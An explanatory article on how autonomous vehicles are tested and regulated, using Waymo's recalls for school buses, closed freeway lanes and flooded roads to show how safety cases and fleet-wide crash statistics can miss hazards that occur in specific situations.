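Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation to test rare events before its cars encounter them. The company says the AI system that grades its driving, called the Critic, evaluates the millions of miles that the fleet drives each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal behaviour and uncomfortable braking, which leaves engineers free to work on the most complex cases. Waymo argues that without a good critic, the driving software could end up evaluating itself.

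The onboard layer that checks planned paths can enforce a traffic rule only if the car's software has recognised that the rule applies. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, a path through that lane may pass every check. Similarly, the Critic can report bad driving only when it recognises it as bad.

A developer can also identify a hazard in advance and still deploy a system that fails to handle it. In August 2026, Waymo gave police hand signals at a crash site as an example of a scene that its driving software has to understand. Three months later, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

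### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken, such as when a working camera loses sight of a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car on a dry road | A flooded lane that the car is known to enter |
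| Unknown | An odd trailer nobody has considered, which the car would pass safely | A burning lorry nobody has considered, which the car would hit |

Developers deal with known hazards by changing the software or keeping the car away from them. They look for unknown hazards through searches, random testing and road driving, and each one they find becomes a known hazard.

A scenario is "known" if the developer knows about it and "unseen" if the agent has not trained on it, so a scenario can be both. For example, engineers may have worried about floods for years while their simulator did not include water. A software change can also make a scenario hazardous, so the sorting is valid only for one version of the software.

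### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put into service. The main claim might be that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on Phoenix freeways at night. One supporting claim would be that the car stays out of closed lanes. Evidence for that could include results from simulated closures, a comparison of how real and simulated cones appear to the sensors, and records of how often closures occur.

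A reviewer can question each of these links separately. If a car enters a closed lane, the developer can see which claim failed and what else depends on it. This kind of argument suits rare failures better than a required mileage, since no practical test drive is long enough to measure how often they occur. Its weakness is that the developer writes it. An auditor can spot poor evidence for a claim about lane closures, but may not notice that a claim about floods is missing.

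### Rules in the United States and at the United Nations

US federal rules do not yet specify how a driverless car must behave in traffic. The government was developing such requirements in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the government has also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

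For now, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after something has gone wrong. Companies must report crashes, and the agency can investigate them and seek recalls. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

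Before deploying in California, a company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase covers 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. The company must also prepare a safety case. Even without a crash, 50,000 miles rules out only rates above about one crash in 17,000 miles, so the safety case has to supply most of the evidence. The department can also restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather it drives in. The state is phasing in some of these provisions.

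A United Nations vehicle-rules forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. The second requires virtual, track and road testing, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises it. Manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems and show that their virtual testing tools are credible, UN News (2026) reports. In practice, they will need evidence of how much simulated results differ from results on the road.

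The January draft of the Global Technical Regulation set no single performance threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Two regulators could therefore disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a vehicle is safe enough. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the beginning of a framework and not definitive validation of the technology.

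### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

The software already included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, when the car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and started driving again.

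The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events on the road. They updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions.

Stopped school buses are common, and the software had features written to handle buses. The failure appeared because an update to one part of the system changed how the car behaved in a situation the update was not meant to address. Tests of the previous version would not have revealed the failure.

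The violations continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The original fault may not have recurred here, since the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer, and a test of the software alone would have missed this failure.

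In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an incident register entry that draws on press reports, most of the reported incidents came after the fix was complete. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year had passed since, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The first fix was clearly not enough, though later changes may have been.

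### Closed freeway lanes

Few drives include a closed freeway lane, but roadworks are a familiar hazard that road authorities often plan in advance. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how its cars recognised closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by Waymo, says the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

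That fix did not work either. Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to Rivers. None caused a collision or an injury. California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the freeway ban six days later, citing an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which is its remedy for now.

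One of the first two groups of incidents involved signs at a ramp, and the other involved cones beside a lane. A fix for one kind of closure may do little for another, which a tester who counts all closures as one type of scenario could easily overlook.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to reach it is likely to misread it too, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. Standard test statistics assume that runs are independent, but they aren't when a fleet meets the same closure all night.

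### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. The error was in the car's response to the hazard, so a better detector would not have prevented it.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It filed the recall report on 6 May. About two weeks later, it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The first restrictions had therefore not been enough. Such a restriction works only if the operator can predict where flooding will occur.

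Any developer would list school buses, roadworks and floods as hazards in advance, but Waymo failed to anticipate how its software would respond to them. Recalls may overrepresent recurring defects, though, because these are easier to identify and recall than one-off failures. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars also keep meeting new and unexpected situations. None of the three recall reports attributes the failures to reinforcement learning or describes what the software had trained on, so the scenarios may have been rare in or absent from the data used to train its neural networks.

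### Why the fleet's average can still be good

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. The figures cover miles driven with no human at the wheel. By August 2026, the fleet had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles.

These are the company's own figures, and they depend on how well the comparison group matches the fleet. Human drivers on rural roads or in snow face risks that a city robotaxi may avoid. A robotaxi company also has to report crashes that two private drivers might settle between themselves, which would make the fleet look worse by comparison. This matters less for serious crashes, which people are more likely to report. The record is still too short to compare deaths, because even 200 million miles without a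 death would fall short of the 275 million needed to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers.

A large reduction in crashes is compatible with very poor driving in particular situations. Suppose construction zones make up one mile in 10,000, and people crash at the same rate everywhere. A fleet has 80% fewer crashes than people on other roads but ten times as many in construction zones. Its overall crash rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is

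0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 10 ≈ 0.201

The overall reduction is 79.9% instead of 80%. Nobody could detect such a small difference in the fleet's crash record, although the cars are dangerous to everyone working in those zones.

None of the closed-lane incidents or school bus citations involved a collision, so they do not affect Waymo's crash record. Crash counts leave out violations that caused no harm, even if a similar violation might cause harm later.

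The choice of denominator also matters. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But a car can only pass a stopped school bus when it meets one, so the rate per encounter is more informative. If the fleet met 1,000 stopped buses in those weeks, it was cited at more than one in 100 of them.

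Before it allows Waymo back onto freeways, the California DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.
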